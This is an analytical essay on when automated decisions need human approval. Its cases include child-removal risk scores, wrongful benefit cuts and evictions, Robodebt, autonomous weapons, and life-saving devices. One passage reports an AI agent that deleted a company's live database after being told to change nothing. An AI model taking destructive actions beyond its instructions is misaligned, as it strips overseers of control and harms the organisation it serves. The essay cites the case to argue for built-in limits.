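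New York's highest court ruled in *Nicholson v. Scoppetta* (2004), a case about children who had witnessed violence against their mothers, that judges must weigh the harm of removing a child against the danger at home. They must also ask whether help or protection could make the home safe. An official who thinks only about the risk of leaving the child at home will nearly always choose removal.

A risk score is a poor basis for an emergency removal because it summarises a family's past and does not show whether a child is in danger now. It could justify visiting the family sooner. If the score is wrong, the family has an unnecessary visit, which is unpleasant and sometimes frightening, but the child stays at home while a person investigates.

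### Does each score need approval?

One view is that a risk score is too many steps away from a child's removal to need human approval in each case. In Colorado, a worker must decide to investigate and an investigator must find serious danger before a child is removed, and only about two in every 100 reported children enter care. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* reports a similar defence from New York's child protection agency, which says its algorithms only decide which cases staff review first.

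The opposing view is that an early score influences everything that follows, because officials cannot remove a child from a family they never visit. In Allegheny, among families whose correct score was above the default line, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the tool was introduced. If one in ten of the 130 additional investigations per 1,000 such families ended in removal, the score would have contributed to 13 removals, even though a person approved each one. The total number of investigations stayed about the same, so fewer families with lower scores were investigated.

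An investigation also leaves a record. Most of the Colorado tool's predictive power comes from past contact with child protection, and according to Defector, New York's tool counts earlier investigations even if they found nothing. A family visited because of one high score may therefore receive a higher one next time. Later officials cannot easily correct this effect if they treat the earlier visits as independent evidence of danger.

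Both views have a point, but they concern different decisions. Requiring another person to approve each score would add little, because a person already decides whether to investigate, and an unnecessary visit is much easier to repair than an unnecessary removal. It matters more that later decisions do not depend on the score. Withholding it from investigators, as Colorado does, is an easy safeguard, and a judge should hear what the investigator saw in the home, regardless of the score. Agencies should also leave past investigations that found nothing out of the score, unless testing shows that including them improves its accuracy enough to justify the effect on those families.

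## Benefit cuts that lead to eviction and debt

A benefit cut can make a family homeless without anyone at the agency deciding that it should. When an agency wrongly stops a payment, a landlord, a lender and perhaps an employer take the next steps, and none of them has to ask whether the agency was right. In child protection, by contrast, officials and judges take each step towards removing a child and can stop at any of them.

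### One household over five months

In this illustrative example, a mother of two rents a flat in an American city for $1,290 a month. She earns $800 from a part-time job and receives $700 in benefits, plus food stamps that cover the food. After rent, she has $210 left for electricity, a phone and bus fares. That is also the average that low-income families have left after rent, the lowest on record, according to *Preliminary Analysis* (Hartley, 2026), a report from Princeton University's Eviction Lab.

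In month 1 the agency's software wrongly stops the $700. She appeals at once, and the agency takes four months to decide.

| Month | What happens | Income | Owed to landlord | Owed to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She borrows $500 from a payday lender and is still $200 short on the rent | $800 | $250 | $500 |
| 2 | She pays the lender's $75 monthly fee and is $775 short | $800 | $1,075 | $500 |
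| 3 | She is $775 short again, and the landlord wins an eviction order | $800 | $2,050 | $500 |
| 4 | The family moves in with her sister | $500 | $2,050 | $685 |
| 5 | She wins the appeal, and the agency pays four months' benefits | $1,500, plus $2,800 in back pay | $0 | $0 |

The landlord adds $50 to the debt each time the rent is late and $150 for the court case. In month 4 she spends $400 on moving and storing furniture, loses $300 in wages from missed shifts, and borrows $185 from her sister. When the back payment arrives, she pays off $2,735 of debt and has $65 left.

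The agency has now repaid every dollar it withheld. She has no debts, but only because she paid no rent in month 4, when she had no home. The error cost her $1,225 in fees, court costs, moving and lost wages, and the back payment covers none of it. A similar flat would require $2,580 for the deposit and first month's rent, which she could save by the end of month 6 if her sister charged her nothing. If the agency also paid her the $1,225, she could save enough a month earlier.

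Neither payment would get her old flat back, and another family may already live there. The eviction would stay on her record, where the next landlord could find it, and the children might have had to change schools.

A faster correction would have prevented most of this. If the agency had corrected the mistake at the end of month 2, she would still have been $175 short after back pay, but she would have kept her home. If it had done so at the end of month 3, she would have been $450 short and could have kept the flat only if the landlord had accepted the arrears instead of enforcing the order.

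*The Constitutional Minimum for the Termination of Welfare Benefits*, a 1969 comment in the Michigan Law Review, describes a case from 1960s New York in which officials stopped a woman's benefits after her landlady wrongly told them that the woman's husband visited every night. While she waited four months for a hearing, she and her four small children were evicted for unpaid rent and moved in with her sister, who had nine children and was also on welfare. The woman's children lost weight and fell ill because she could not buy enough food.

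### A hearing before the cut

The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed New York's procedure for stopping benefits in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The city gave claimants seven days' notice and let them object in writing to a senior official. They could argue their case in person only at a hearing after the payments had stopped. The rules required that hearing within ten working days, but officials did not meet the deadline.

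The Court held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes someone's liberty or property, required a hearing before payments stopped. The claimant had to be able to speak, bring evidence and question witnesses, and the official who made the original decision could not preside, but a full trial was unnecessary. The Court reasoned that wrongly stopping payments could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Someone who has to spend the day looking for food is also less able to appeal.

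*Goldberg* protects people who already receive a benefit, but an applicant has no payment for the state to continue. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, describes Robert Austin, who was living in his car in El Paso with his young daughter in December 2022. He applied that month for food stamps, cash aid and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) for her. They qualified, but Texas's automated system refused them. An organisation that counts only cuts as adverse actions would miss people like Austin, who may be in greater need than someone whose payments have just stopped.

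### A hearing after the cut

Six years later, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. George Eldridge had received them for several years when officials decided that he was no longer disabled. To decide whether he should have had a hearing first, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* set out a test that American courts still use. They weigh:

1. the private interest at stake;
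2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it, and how far additional safeguards would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and work that the safeguards would involve.

On the private interest, the Court found that Eldridge needed the money less than a welfare claimant would, because disability benefits depend on past earnings and some recipients have savings or a working spouse. On the risk of error, it thought that doctors' reports made these decisions more reliable than welfare decisions, which often depend on whether a witness is believable. Officials had eventually reversed 12.2% of refusals and cuts. About three-quarters of those reversals came at an early stage that took a median of two months, and the later stages reversed the remaining 3.3%. However, as many as 58.6% of the decisions appealed beyond the early stage were reversed.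 On the government's interest, the Court expected that nearly everyone would appeal if payments continued until the hearing.

The Court's reasoning assumed that back pay fully compensates people. Since a successful claimant received everything the agency had withheld, the Court said, his "sole interest" was in being paid without interruption. Its own figures make that assumption hard to accept. In 1965 the median family of a disabled worker had an income of $2,836 and $940 in cash, stocks and bonds, enough to replace about four months' income, while the wait for a decision after a hearing exceeded a year.

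The Court replied that other programmes would help. Many of the poorest disability claimants also received Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a benefit for disabled people on low incomes that provided a hearing before payments stopped. But SSI used the same definition of disability, so someone wrongly found fit for work would normally not qualify for SSI either, and would have to rely on food stamps and any state or city aid.

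Eldridge's case was worse than the Court's reasoning suggested. Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that after the benefits stopped, Eldridge lost his house to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and he, his wife and their children slept in one bed. Eldridge had not finished his appeals within the agency, and the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23* explains that the Court heard the case partly because he had a plausible claim that back pay would not compensate him. The Court then decided the case as though back pay would compensate him.

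The three *Mathews* factors are still a sensible way to assess automated decisions, provided that the private interest includes the losses that commonly follow a benefit cut. The case is also a weak precedent for letting software stop payments without human review. Before Eldridge lost his benefits, a doctor and a disability specialist had reviewed his file, officials had told him their reasons and invited him to reply, and a federal examiner had checked the result. The Court considered whether he needed a hearing in addition to these human checks. Since the 1980s, Congress has let most people in his position keep their payments while they appeal a finding that they have recovered, although they may have to repay the money if they lose.

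### What happens after people lose benefits

Eldridge and the New York mother may have been unusually unlucky, so it matters how often losing benefits causes people to lose their homes. Comparing people who lose benefits with people who keep them would be misleading, as a similar comparison would be for detention.

The largest American evidence on evictions comes from Tennessee, which removed about 190,000 people from Medicaid in 2005 to save money. Ashley Bradford and two other economists compared its counties with those of other Southern states (Georgia Tech, *Medicaid ‘Unwinding’ Could Lead to Eviction Crisis*). Eviction filings rose 27.6% more in Tennessee than in the other states, and completed evictions rose 24.5% more. The data covered 2000 to 2009 (Axios, *Medicaid enrollment cuts led to more evictions, study finds*, 2024).

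People who lose health insurance may have to pay for treatment with their rent money, or go without treatment and become too ill to work. Even so, the increase is surprisingly large for a cut that affected about 3% of the state's population. The data did not identify individual tenants, and the period included a financial crisis that may have affected some states more than others, so the cut may not account for the whole increase.

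Deza, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *Losing Medicaid and Crime* that crime, especially non-violent crime, rose after Tennessee's Medicaid cut. When other states expanded Medicaid, annual evictions fell by 1.15 for every 1,000 rented homes, according to research summarised by the Russell Sage Foundation. Fetzer, Sen and Souza found that arrears and evictions rose substantially after the British government cut rent subsidies.

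There is stronger evidence on the harm that eviction itself does. In *Eviction and Poverty in American Cities*, Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2022) studied housing courts in New York City and in Cook County, which includes Chicago. These courts assign cases to judges at random, so they could use the method that Dobbie and colleagues used for bail. They needed it because tenants' earnings had typically been falling, and their hospital visits rising, for two years before they reached court.

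In the first year after the landlord filed the case, an eviction order raised the chance that a tenant stayed in an emergency shelter by 3.4 percentage points, to about four times the rate among tenants whom judges did not evict. Hospital visits rose by 29%. Earnings fell by $323 a quarter in the first year and $613 a quarter in the second, about $3,700 in total. The damage to tenants' credit records was more than twice as large five to six years after the case as in the first two years. Evicted tenants did not end up in poorer neighbourhoods, and the fall in employment was too small to distinguish from chance.

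These estimates are for tenants whose eviction cases could have gone either way, whatever had caused their arrears. They probably understate the harm to someone like the mother in the example, because she would otherwise have had a secure home, while these tenants were already struggling to keep theirs. But she also had a benefit to return to, which many of them did not.

The effects of losing income can last even longer. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith, in *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?*, studied young people who had received SSI as disabled children. Under a reform signed on 22 August 1996, officials reviewed the eligibility of those who turned 18 after that date. Nearly everyone who had turned 18 earlier moved onto the adult programme without a review. Birthdays are close to random, so the economists could compare people who turned 18 just before and just after the cutoff. Those removed by the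 review lost nearly $10,000 a year.

Over the next two decades, removal increased criminal charges by 20%, from 2.04 to 2.50 per person. Charges for offences that bring in money, such as theft, fraud and prostitution, rose by 60%. The chance of being in prison in a given year rose from 4.7% to 7.6%. Removal also led some people into steady work, but it was twice as likely to lead to a charge for a money-making offence.

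Many people in the comparison group also lost SSI eventually, so the gap in benefits between the groups shrank from 45 percentage points to 14. But the gap in imprisonment stayed about the same. Losing SSI at 18 seems to have changed the course of people's lives in a way that losing it later did not.

Officials had found that these young people did not meet the adult rules, so the removals were not mistakes. The study shows the effect of losing the money, whether or not the decision was correct. Neither this study nor the Medicaid and eviction studies show what would have happened if officials had paid the money back after four months. Back pay would presumably reduce the harm, but by an unknown amount.

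### Home care in Arkansas

Some benefits are services, which an agency cannot provide retroactively. Arkansas provides carers who help disabled people at home with washing, eating and getting out of bed. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and decided how many hours they needed. The state then introduced an algorithm that used the nurse's answers to place people in categories, each with a fixed number of hours. The algorithm cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse who visited her could not change the result.

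Legal aid lawyers sued, and the case exposed errors in how the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the state from using the algorithm on the plaintiffs. The court agreed that they faced irreparable harm, because some had gone without food, sat in soiled clothes or become sicker for lack of care. The next year, a judge struck down the underlying rule because the state had not properly notified the public before adopting it.

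Restoring Dobbs's hours helped her from then on, but extra care this month cannot make up for a meal she missed last month. The state had also kept a nurse in the process without the power to overrule the algorithm. A nurse with that power might have protected Dobbs on the day of the visit.

### Indiana and Omega Young

In 2006 Indiana hired a group of companies led by IBM to handle applications and renewals for Medicaid, food stamps and cash aid, in a ten-year contract worth more than $1 billion. Call centres and document scanning replaced caseworkers who knew their claimants. If a form was missing or a claimant missed an appointment, the system could close the case for "failure to cooperate", often without explaining what had gone wrong. The governor cancelled the contract in 2009.

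Omega Young, who had cancer, missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid because she was in hospital, and lost her coverage. The Contrarian reports that she won her appeal the day after she died. Her cancer was already terminal, so losing Medicaid probably did not cause her death, but it left her without coverage while she was dying. Retroactive Medicaid can pay for treatment a patient has already had, but it cannot make up for treatment the patient put off for fear of the bill.

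A hearing before the cut might not have protected her. Under the federal Medicaid rules that followed *Goldberg*, a state must continue coverage during an appeal if the person asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect, usually within ten days of the notice. Someone in the hospital may not open the letter in time. A caseworker who had phoned her before closing the case would probably have learned where she was. Indiana's highest court later held that the state's notices were too vague to satisfy due process, a ruling that helped people who could read the notices and respond.

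Eligible people still lose Medicaid over paperwork. According to *Loss of Medicaid Coverage During the Renewal Process*, about half of the people states removed from Medicaid for any reason did not move to any other insurance that researchers could identify. Congress added work requirements for some adults in 2025, and *Minimizing H.R.1-related Medicaid coverage disruptions for high-risk patients* cites an official projection that more than 5.2 million people will lose coverage over a decade because they cannot meet the requirements or prove they are exempt. The law requires states to use automated systems to find people who comply or are exempt. This is meant to reduce wrongful cuts, but it could also cause them if a state treats a failure to find someone's records as proof that they did not work.

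### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, created debts instead of stopping payments. Benefit claimants had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the software compared those reports with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the claimant did not produce evidence such as old payslips, the software divided the annual income by 26 and used the result as the claimant's earnings for every fortnight.

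Suppose a student works for the first half of the tax year and earns A$13,000. She then loses the job and claims a benefit for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. The software spreads her wages over the whole year, at A$500 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she received the benefit. Under a simplified version of the real rules, each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight reduces the benefit by 50 cents, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$175 a fortnight. She gets a bill for A$2,275, although she owes nothing.

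Officials had previously checked about 20,000 such mismatches a year by hand, often by asking employers. The software could send up to 20,000 notices a week because it left the checking to claimants, some of whom needed payslips from jobs they had left years before. The government used debt collectors and took tax refunds to recover the money.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Averaged income was not enough to establish a debt under Australian law, and government lawyers had raised doubts about the plan before it began. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

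By 2021 the government had agreed to cancel or refund the debts. The judge who approved the settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs, or less than A$260 per person. Claimants sought more after the Commission's evidence appeared, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval. Shared equally, that would be about A$1,100 each, which may be ample for someone who repaid a small sum and got it back, but far too little for someone who lost a home or a relative.

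### Paying people who turn out to be ineligible

Continuing payments until a person has checked the decision also means paying some people who have no right to the money. The Court in *Goldberg* accepted that the state would probably never recover this money, because people on welfare have little that a court could seize. Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying even people who deliberately cheated. He also predicted that agencies would take longer to approve new claims if they could not easily end them. The majority in *Mathews* added that in a programme with a limited budget, the money may come out of other claimants' benefits.

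These objections are fair, and they are stronger when most of the agency's cuts are correct. Agencies recover some overpayments, usually by withholding part of a later benefit. In 2023 the Social Security Administration recovered about $4.9 billion, but $23 billion was still outstanding at the end of the year. Most of that debt was unrelated to appeals. Withholding also works least well for the people at issue here, because someone who turns out to be ineligible has no later benefit to withhold from.

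It is therefore safer to assume that most money paid to ineligible people during an appeal will not be recovered, and to limit the amount. If the mother in the example had been ineligible, four months of continued payments would have cost the agency $2,800. A decision within one month would have cut this to $700, and would have spared an eligible claimant most of the worry. The *Goldberg* majority also recommended prompt hearings. Nor should an agency assume that everyone its software flags is ineligible. Michigan's system accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and The Contrarian reports that an audit found 93% of its flags were wrong.

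A correct cut can also save less than it appears to. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith estimated that removing a young person from SSI saved taxpayers about $49,100 over two decades, through lower spending on benefits and Medicaid and higher tax revenue. The resulting increase in crime cost $41,000 in policing, courts and prisons, and victims lost another $85,600. These estimates are for 18-year-olds who lost the income permanently, so they do not apply to a pensioner or to a cut of a few weeks.

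Recovering a debt can also start a cascade. In 2025 the Social Security Administration raised its default withholding for debts from 10% to 50% of a retirement or disability payment, though people can ask for a lower rate. At 50%, the mother in the example would lose $350 a month, but she has only $210 left after rent. If the debt were a mistake, she could fall behind on rent again before anyone reviewed it.

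## Deaths from acting and irreversible harm from waiting

Death is the clearest reason to require a person's approval before a system acts, because nobody can correct a wrongful death. A family that loses its home to a mistaken benefit cut, by contrast, may eventually find another. But death is also the strongest reason against requiring approval, because people die while decisions are waiting for it.

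### Approving a weapon and approving each strike

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further approval. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A remotely piloted drone is different if its operator decides on every attack.

The US military first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, and the current version is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces receive it for use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the head of research at the first review and the head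 of acquisition at the second.

Testing has to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. If the military substantially changes the weapon's algorithms or targets, it needs both approvals again.

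Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from this review. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attack, provided they fire at objects such as missiles and drones. Officials can also waive the review for urgent military need, according to *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

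The directive says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. The Harvard clinic objects that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in Pentagon policy. When the Pentagon reissued the directive, the official responsible for it said that it did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

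The senior officials know how the weapon performed in tests, but they cannot know whether a bus full of civilians will be parked beside a radar truck when it attacks. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. Whether harm is disproportionate depends on who is near the target at the time. Officials who give approval in advance can only limit the circumstances of an attack, for instance by letting the weapon attack radars in one stretch of sea for one hour. A person who approves each strike can check the surroundings, if they have the time and a clear view.

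Human approval does not guarantee a correct target either. The Pentagon has been investigating a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. If that is true and American forces carried out the strike, a person must have approved it.

American policy may be moving further from human approval of each strike. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes an expected move from people starting each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too much on AI. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*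 (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, so the directive's 2023 requirements may not last.

### The search for a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. The restrictions in its 2021 position included limits on the kinds of target, on how long and where a weapon may operate, and on its use where civilians are present. People would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. These limits would be set in advance, so a person would not have to approve every shot at an incoming missile.

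States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In 2022, China proposed banning only weapons that combined several features, including being impossible to stop after launch. Ukraine has more recent experience of drone warfare than almost any other country, yet LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists it among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.

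The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Its members decide by consensus, so a few opponents were enough to block it, and several formal meetings had already been cancelled that week because of Russian procedural objections, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the convention's members agreed to give a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The Red Cross called this a missed opportunity and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution, backed by 163 states in October, that called for negotiations. States that want a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster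 munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia have joined neither of those treaties, which suggests they probably wouldn't join a separate treaty on autonomous weapons either.

### Executions that wait for a court

Courts have long required approval before an execution. In US federal cases, a judge must stay (postpone) a death sentence if the defendant appeals, and the defendant does not have to show that execution would do irreparable harm. Justice Lewis Powell wrote in 1985 that such harm "is necessarily present in capital cases". Most states with the death penalty review every death sentence even if the prisoner does not ask.

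These reviews find many mistakes. More than 200 people sentenced to death in the United States since 1973 have later been exonerated, typically after more than a decade, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. Samuel Gross and colleagues (2014) reported in *PNAS* that of 7,482 people sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004, 117 (1.6%) had been exonerated by the end of 2004. But many others had been moved from death row to a life sentence, after which lawyers and courts paid much less attention to their cases. The researchers estimated that at least 4.1% would have been exonerated if everyone had remained under threat of execution, and used that figure to estimate how many people sentenced to death are innocent.

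That gap suggests that much depends on the reviewers' effort, because the same people, convicted on the same evidence, were more likely to be cleared while they still faced execution. An organisation that requires human approval for its gravest decisions should expect the reviews to be only as good as the time and money put into them.

The protection also weakens as the execution approaches. After the ordinary appeals, an execution normally goes ahead unless a court stops it, and the US Supreme Court said in *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019) that last-minute stays should be "the extreme exception". On 25 September 2007, Michael Richard's lawyers asked Texas's highest criminal court to stay open past five o'clock because computer trouble had delayed their papers. The presiding judge refused, and Texas executed Richard that night. A rule requiring human approval protects people only if the action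 is held when the approver is absent.

Delaying an execution also does harm. Prisoners now spend about two decades on death row, which is a harm in itself if they are innocent, and victims' families wait as long. But the prisoner is already in custody, so delay seldom endangers anyone else, and few other decisions can be checked for so long at so little risk.

### Deaths in a queue

For people too ill to work, delay can be more dangerous than acting. The US Government Accountability Office found that about 9 million people appealed between the fiscal years 2008 and 2019 after the Social Security Administration refused them disability benefits, and that 109,725 of them, about 1.2%, died before a final decision. The median wait reached 839 days for people who appealed in 2015, though it fell afterwards.

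Martin O'Malley, then head of the agency, told Congress in 2024 that about 30,000 people had died in fiscal year 2023 while waiting for a decision. That figure covers more people than the auditors' count, which included only those who had appealed, so it does not mean that the number of deaths has tripled. In 2023, even a first decision took more than seven months on average.

Neither figure shows how many people died because of the wait. Applicants are seriously ill, and many would have died however quickly the agency answered. Some would have been refused. But money does seem to affect survival. Alexander Gelber and colleagues, in *Disability Insurance Income Saves Lives* (2023), used sharp changes in the benefit formula to compare similar recipients who received slightly different amounts. Among those with low incomes, an extra $1,000 a year reduced annual deaths by 1.8 to 3.5 per 1,000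 people. The study covered only people already receiving benefits, so the effect on people still waiting could be larger or smaller.

When a claimant dies waiting, the back pay does not always reach the family. For Supplemental Security Income, the agency generally pays it only to a surviving spouse, or to a parent if the claimant was a child, and otherwise it is never paid.

A check on each decision could take far less than 839 days, and the wait had more to do with staff shortages and several stages of appeal than with any rule about software. Still, long waits can result when an agency requires a person to make each decision and does not employ enough people to do so. Asylum appellants in Britain face the same problem, though they can usually stay in the country while they wait.

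### Custody until somebody signs

Waiting can also deprive people of their liberty. In January 2023 the US Justice Department reported that more than a quarter of the people Louisiana released between January and April 2022 had been held past their release dates. Nearly a quarter of those had been held at least 90 days too long. Prisoners stayed in jail until staff had received the court's papers and calculated their sentences.

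No one disputed that these people were already legally entitled to leave. Only paperwork and arithmetic remained, and software could do both on the day of sentencing. If it made a mistake, the state might release someone a week early and have to return them to custody. That could be serious if the person committed a crime in the meantime, but holding thousands of people for weeks is a lot of harm to accept in order to prevent it.

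Other release decisions require judgement. Between 2005 and 2012, English courts imposed sentences of imprisonment for public protection. Prisoners serving these sentences can leave after a minimum term, but only when the Parole Board is satisfied that they are safe. Parliament abolished the sentence for new cases, but more than 2,000 people were still in prison under it in 2025, including some whose minimum terms had ended many years before. The board may have good reason to keep a dangerous man in prison, but it is much harder to defend keeping him there because his hearing has been postponed.

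In both cases the person loses something while waiting for a decision. Before requiring approval, an organisation should therefore ask what will happen to the person in the meantime, since delaying a man's deportation leaves him at home with his family, but delaying his release keeps him in a cell.

### Devices that act at once

An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heartbeat and gives an electric shock if the rhythm becomes deadly. In the worst of these rhythms the heart stops pumping, and the patient usually loses consciousness within seconds. Without treatment, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10% each minute. A doctor could not read the trace and approve the shock in time, so the doctor sets the device's limits in advance and the patient agrees to them.

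Arthur Moss and colleagues (2012) tested those limits in MADIT-RIT, a trial of 1,500 patients with implanted defibrillators. Devices with conventional settings treated any heart rate of 170 beats a minute or more after a few seconds. A second group of devices ignored rates below 200, and a third waited a minute before treating rates between 170 and 199. About 20% of patients with conventional settings received treatment for a rhythm that did not need it, compared with 4% of the second group and 5% of the third. Over an average of 17 months, 6.6% of the conventional group died, compared with 3.2% of the second group and 4.3% of the third, though the difference between the conventional and third groups could be due to chance.

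Many of the slower rhythms stopped by themselves, so a device that acted at once did more harm than one that waited. Acting quickly is valuable only when the danger leaves no time to wait, and a device can make that distinction for each rhythm. The trial also shows that an organisation can test limits before relying on them, which it cannot do with an official's judgement in a single emergency.

Portable defibrillators in stations and offices analyse the patient's heart rhythm and usually give a shock only after a bystander presses a button. The bystander cannot judge the diagnosis but can see whether anyone is touching the patient, so the approval covers only what the person can check in a second or two.

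Automatic emergency brakes act without waiting for the driver. A driver who takes a second and a half to react at 60 miles an hour travels about 40 metres before touching the brake. When the US road safety agency issued a rule in 2024 requiring automatic braking on new cars, it estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. Cars sometimes brake when nothing is in the way, and in 2022 the agency opened an investigation after 354 complaints about Teslas that slowed unexpectedly. A needless stop on a motorway can kill, so the rule also requires tests of whether a car ignores harmless objects, such as a steel plate in the road.

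### When checking takes longer than the danger allows

Each of these devices responds to a danger that leaves less time than a competent check would take. An alert has to reach someone, who then has to find the facts that might show the system is wrong and decide. If the harm will happen before then, no one can properly approve each action, even if the process is officially labeled human approval.

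During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The battery's software had mistaken the aircraft for a missile aimed at the battery, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. It also found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A person had approved the shot, but a minute was too short for a real check.

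An organisation has three choices when there is no time for approval. It can set limits in advance, let the system take a provisional measure, or decline to automate the action. A provisional measure is a limited, quickly reversible step that holds until a person decides.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) combines these choices in a proposal for software security. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", a class of actions that the software may take at full speed and that people audit afterwards. The envelope contains only actions that the organisation can reverse within a tolerable time, such as disconnecting a computer that is leaking data. Actions outside it wait for approval, and if they cannot wait, the software may not take them. Ghanem describes a case from 2025 in which an AI agent deleted a company's live database although it had been told to change nothing.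 The company recovered the data from a backup. Limits therefore work better when they are built into what a system is able to do than when they are only instructions.

The proposal rests on argument rather than testing, and its condition is too strict for some uses. People accept implanted defibrillators and automatic braking, even though a shock to the heart or a collision caused by needless braking is irreversible, because a mistaken action usually does far less harm than a missed one. Patients with implants have also agreed to the risk, unlike a stranger in a weapon's path. Reversibility is a good default for an envelope, but an envelope can also include irreversible actions if they prevent much more harm than they cause and testing has shown how often they go wrong.

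The times in the following table are rough judgements, meant to show how the comparison works.

| Situation | Time before harm | Time for a competent check | Arrangement that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing someone from the country | Days or weeks | Hours | Approval of each removal |
| Deadly heart rhythm | Seconds to minutes | Longer than the patient has | Limits set in advance |
| Missile approaching a ship | A minute or less | Several minutes | Limits set in advance, objects only |
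| Suspicious transfer from a bank account | Minutes | Hours | Provisional hold on the payment |
| Disability claim from someone with no income | Weeks | Months | Provisional payments |
| Attacking a person whom software takes for a fighter | Seconds or minutes | Often longer | No automation |

Disability claims show how a provisional measure can work. The Social Security Administration can pay Supplemental Security Income for up to six months to applicants whose conditions make approval likely, while it decides their claims. If it then finds that they are not disabled, they normally keep the money. Some payments go to people who do not qualify, but those who do qualify get money while they wait.

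A provisional measure needs a time limit. If a bank holds a payment and nobody reviews it for a month, the bank has in effect refused it, and the customer may lose a flat if the payment was the rent. A hold stays provisional if it expires after a day or two, or passes automatically to a more senior person. Likewise, when authorities remove a child in an emergency, a judge must hear the case within days.

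The last row of the table is disputed. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they would not act out of fear or anger. If he is right, refusing to automate would lead to more civilian deaths. But comparing the weapons with soldiers would require evidence of how both perform among real civilians, which is hard to collect without first using the weapons among them. Without such evidence, the case for leaving the decision to humans is stronger for attacks on people than for defence against missiles.

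### Are omissions less serious than acts?

An official who signs a wrongful removal may have to explain it to a judge, but one who leaves a file unread for a year seldom has to explain anything, even if the claimant dies. People judge each other in much the same way. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990) asked people to imagine that a disease would kill 10 in 10,000 children and that a vaccine would prevent it but kill some children. Many would refuse the vaccine unless it killed far fewer than 10, even though refusing meant more deaths. Later studies have found this preference for not acting weaker in some settings, but it appears often enough to affect how officials behave.

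The philosopher James Rachels (1975) argued that the difference between acting and failing to act does not matter morally in itself. He imagined one man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another who plans to do the same but finds the child already drowning and watches without helping. Few would call the second man better. The example is persuasive, but it gives both men the same wicked motive. An official with 500 files to read is in a different position, because reading one sooner means reading another later.

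Philippa Foot (1967) argued that duties not to harm people are generally stricter than duties to help them, which is why a doctor may not kill one patient to save five others with his organs. This explains why a wrongful removal seems worse than a late benefit, because the agency has taken away something the person had and would have kept. There is also a practical reason for caution, since a wrongful act has an identifiable victim and a fairly certain cause, while it is often unclear whether a late payment caused a death.

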